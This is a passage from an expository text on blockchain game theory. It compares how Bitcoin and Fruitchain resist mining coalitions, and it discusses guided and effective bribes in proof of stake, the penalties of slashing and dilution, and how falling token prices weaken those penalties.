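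Kiayias and Stouka (2020), in *Coalition-Safe Equilibria with Virtual Payoffs*, compared this design with Bitcoin. They asked whether a coalition could gain more than a trivial amount by breaking the rules while everyone else followed them:

| What the coalition wants | Bitcoin, fixed difficulty | Bitcoin, adjustable difficulty | Fruitchain, fixed difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| More total income, after costs | Can't gain, even with all miners but one | Can gain | Can't gain, even with all miners but one |
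| A larger share of all rewards | Can gain | Can gain | Can't gain with less than half of the miners |

Bitcoin also passes the test in the first row, because orphaning a rival's block doesn't raise anyone's total income when difficulty is fixed. Fruitchain's advantage is in the second row. But a real network has to adjust its difficulty as machines join and leave, and Kiayias and Stouka leave that case open. Their model also counts only the protocol's own rewards and the costs of mining, so it doesn't show that Fruitchain's miners would refuse a bribe from outside.

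### Penalties and falling token prices

A network could also punish participants who accept bribes. *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias, 2024) studies this for proof of stake. The briber in its model wants to create conflicting versions of the ledger, for example to double-spend.

They distinguish two kinds of bribe. A guided bribe pays anyone who breaks the rules as instructed, even if the attack fails. It is then not an equilibrium for everyone to stay honest, because each participant could take the money without changing the outcome. In one equilibrium everyone accepts, and in others some accept but too few for the attack to succeed. An effective bribe pays only if the attack succeeds. Like the conditional bribes described earlier, it has one equilibrium in which everyone refuses and another in which everyone accepts.

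Karakostas and colleagues examined two penalties for guided bribes. Slashing confiscates a deposit that participants lock up in advance. Dilution excludes offenders from newly issued tokens. It requires no deposit, but it reduces the value of ordinary users' holdings. Under suitable conditions, either penalty can make honesty an equilibrium.

But the penalties don't remove the equilibrium in which everyone accepts the bribe, and a fall in the token's price makes that equilibrium cheaper for the briber to maintain. Suppose a participant has a deposit of 100 tokens worth $1 each, and everyone else has taken the bribe. The attack will succeed whatever this participant does, but refusing saves the deposit. The briber therefore has to offer more than the deposit will be worth after the attack, which is $80 if the token's price falls by 20% but only $10 if it falls by 90%.

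Slashing wouldn't work in Bitcoin, because proof-of-work miners lock up no deposit that the network could confiscate. The result that a price fall makes the bribe cheaper by shrinking the penalty doesn't apply either, for the same reason. Dilution needs no deposit, but the network would have to know whom to exclude, and a miner can use a new address for every block. The difference between guided and effective bribes doesn't depend on deposits, so it may apply to miners too. However, the proofs assume that participants hold tokens in proportion to their power, and a miner that sells its coins immediately has less to lose from a falling price.

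Even on a proof-of-stake network, these penalties might not help Alice. The network can penalize a participant for signing two conflicting blocks because the signatures prove it, but a block that leaves out Alice's claim looks like any other, so the network has no comparable proof of the omission.
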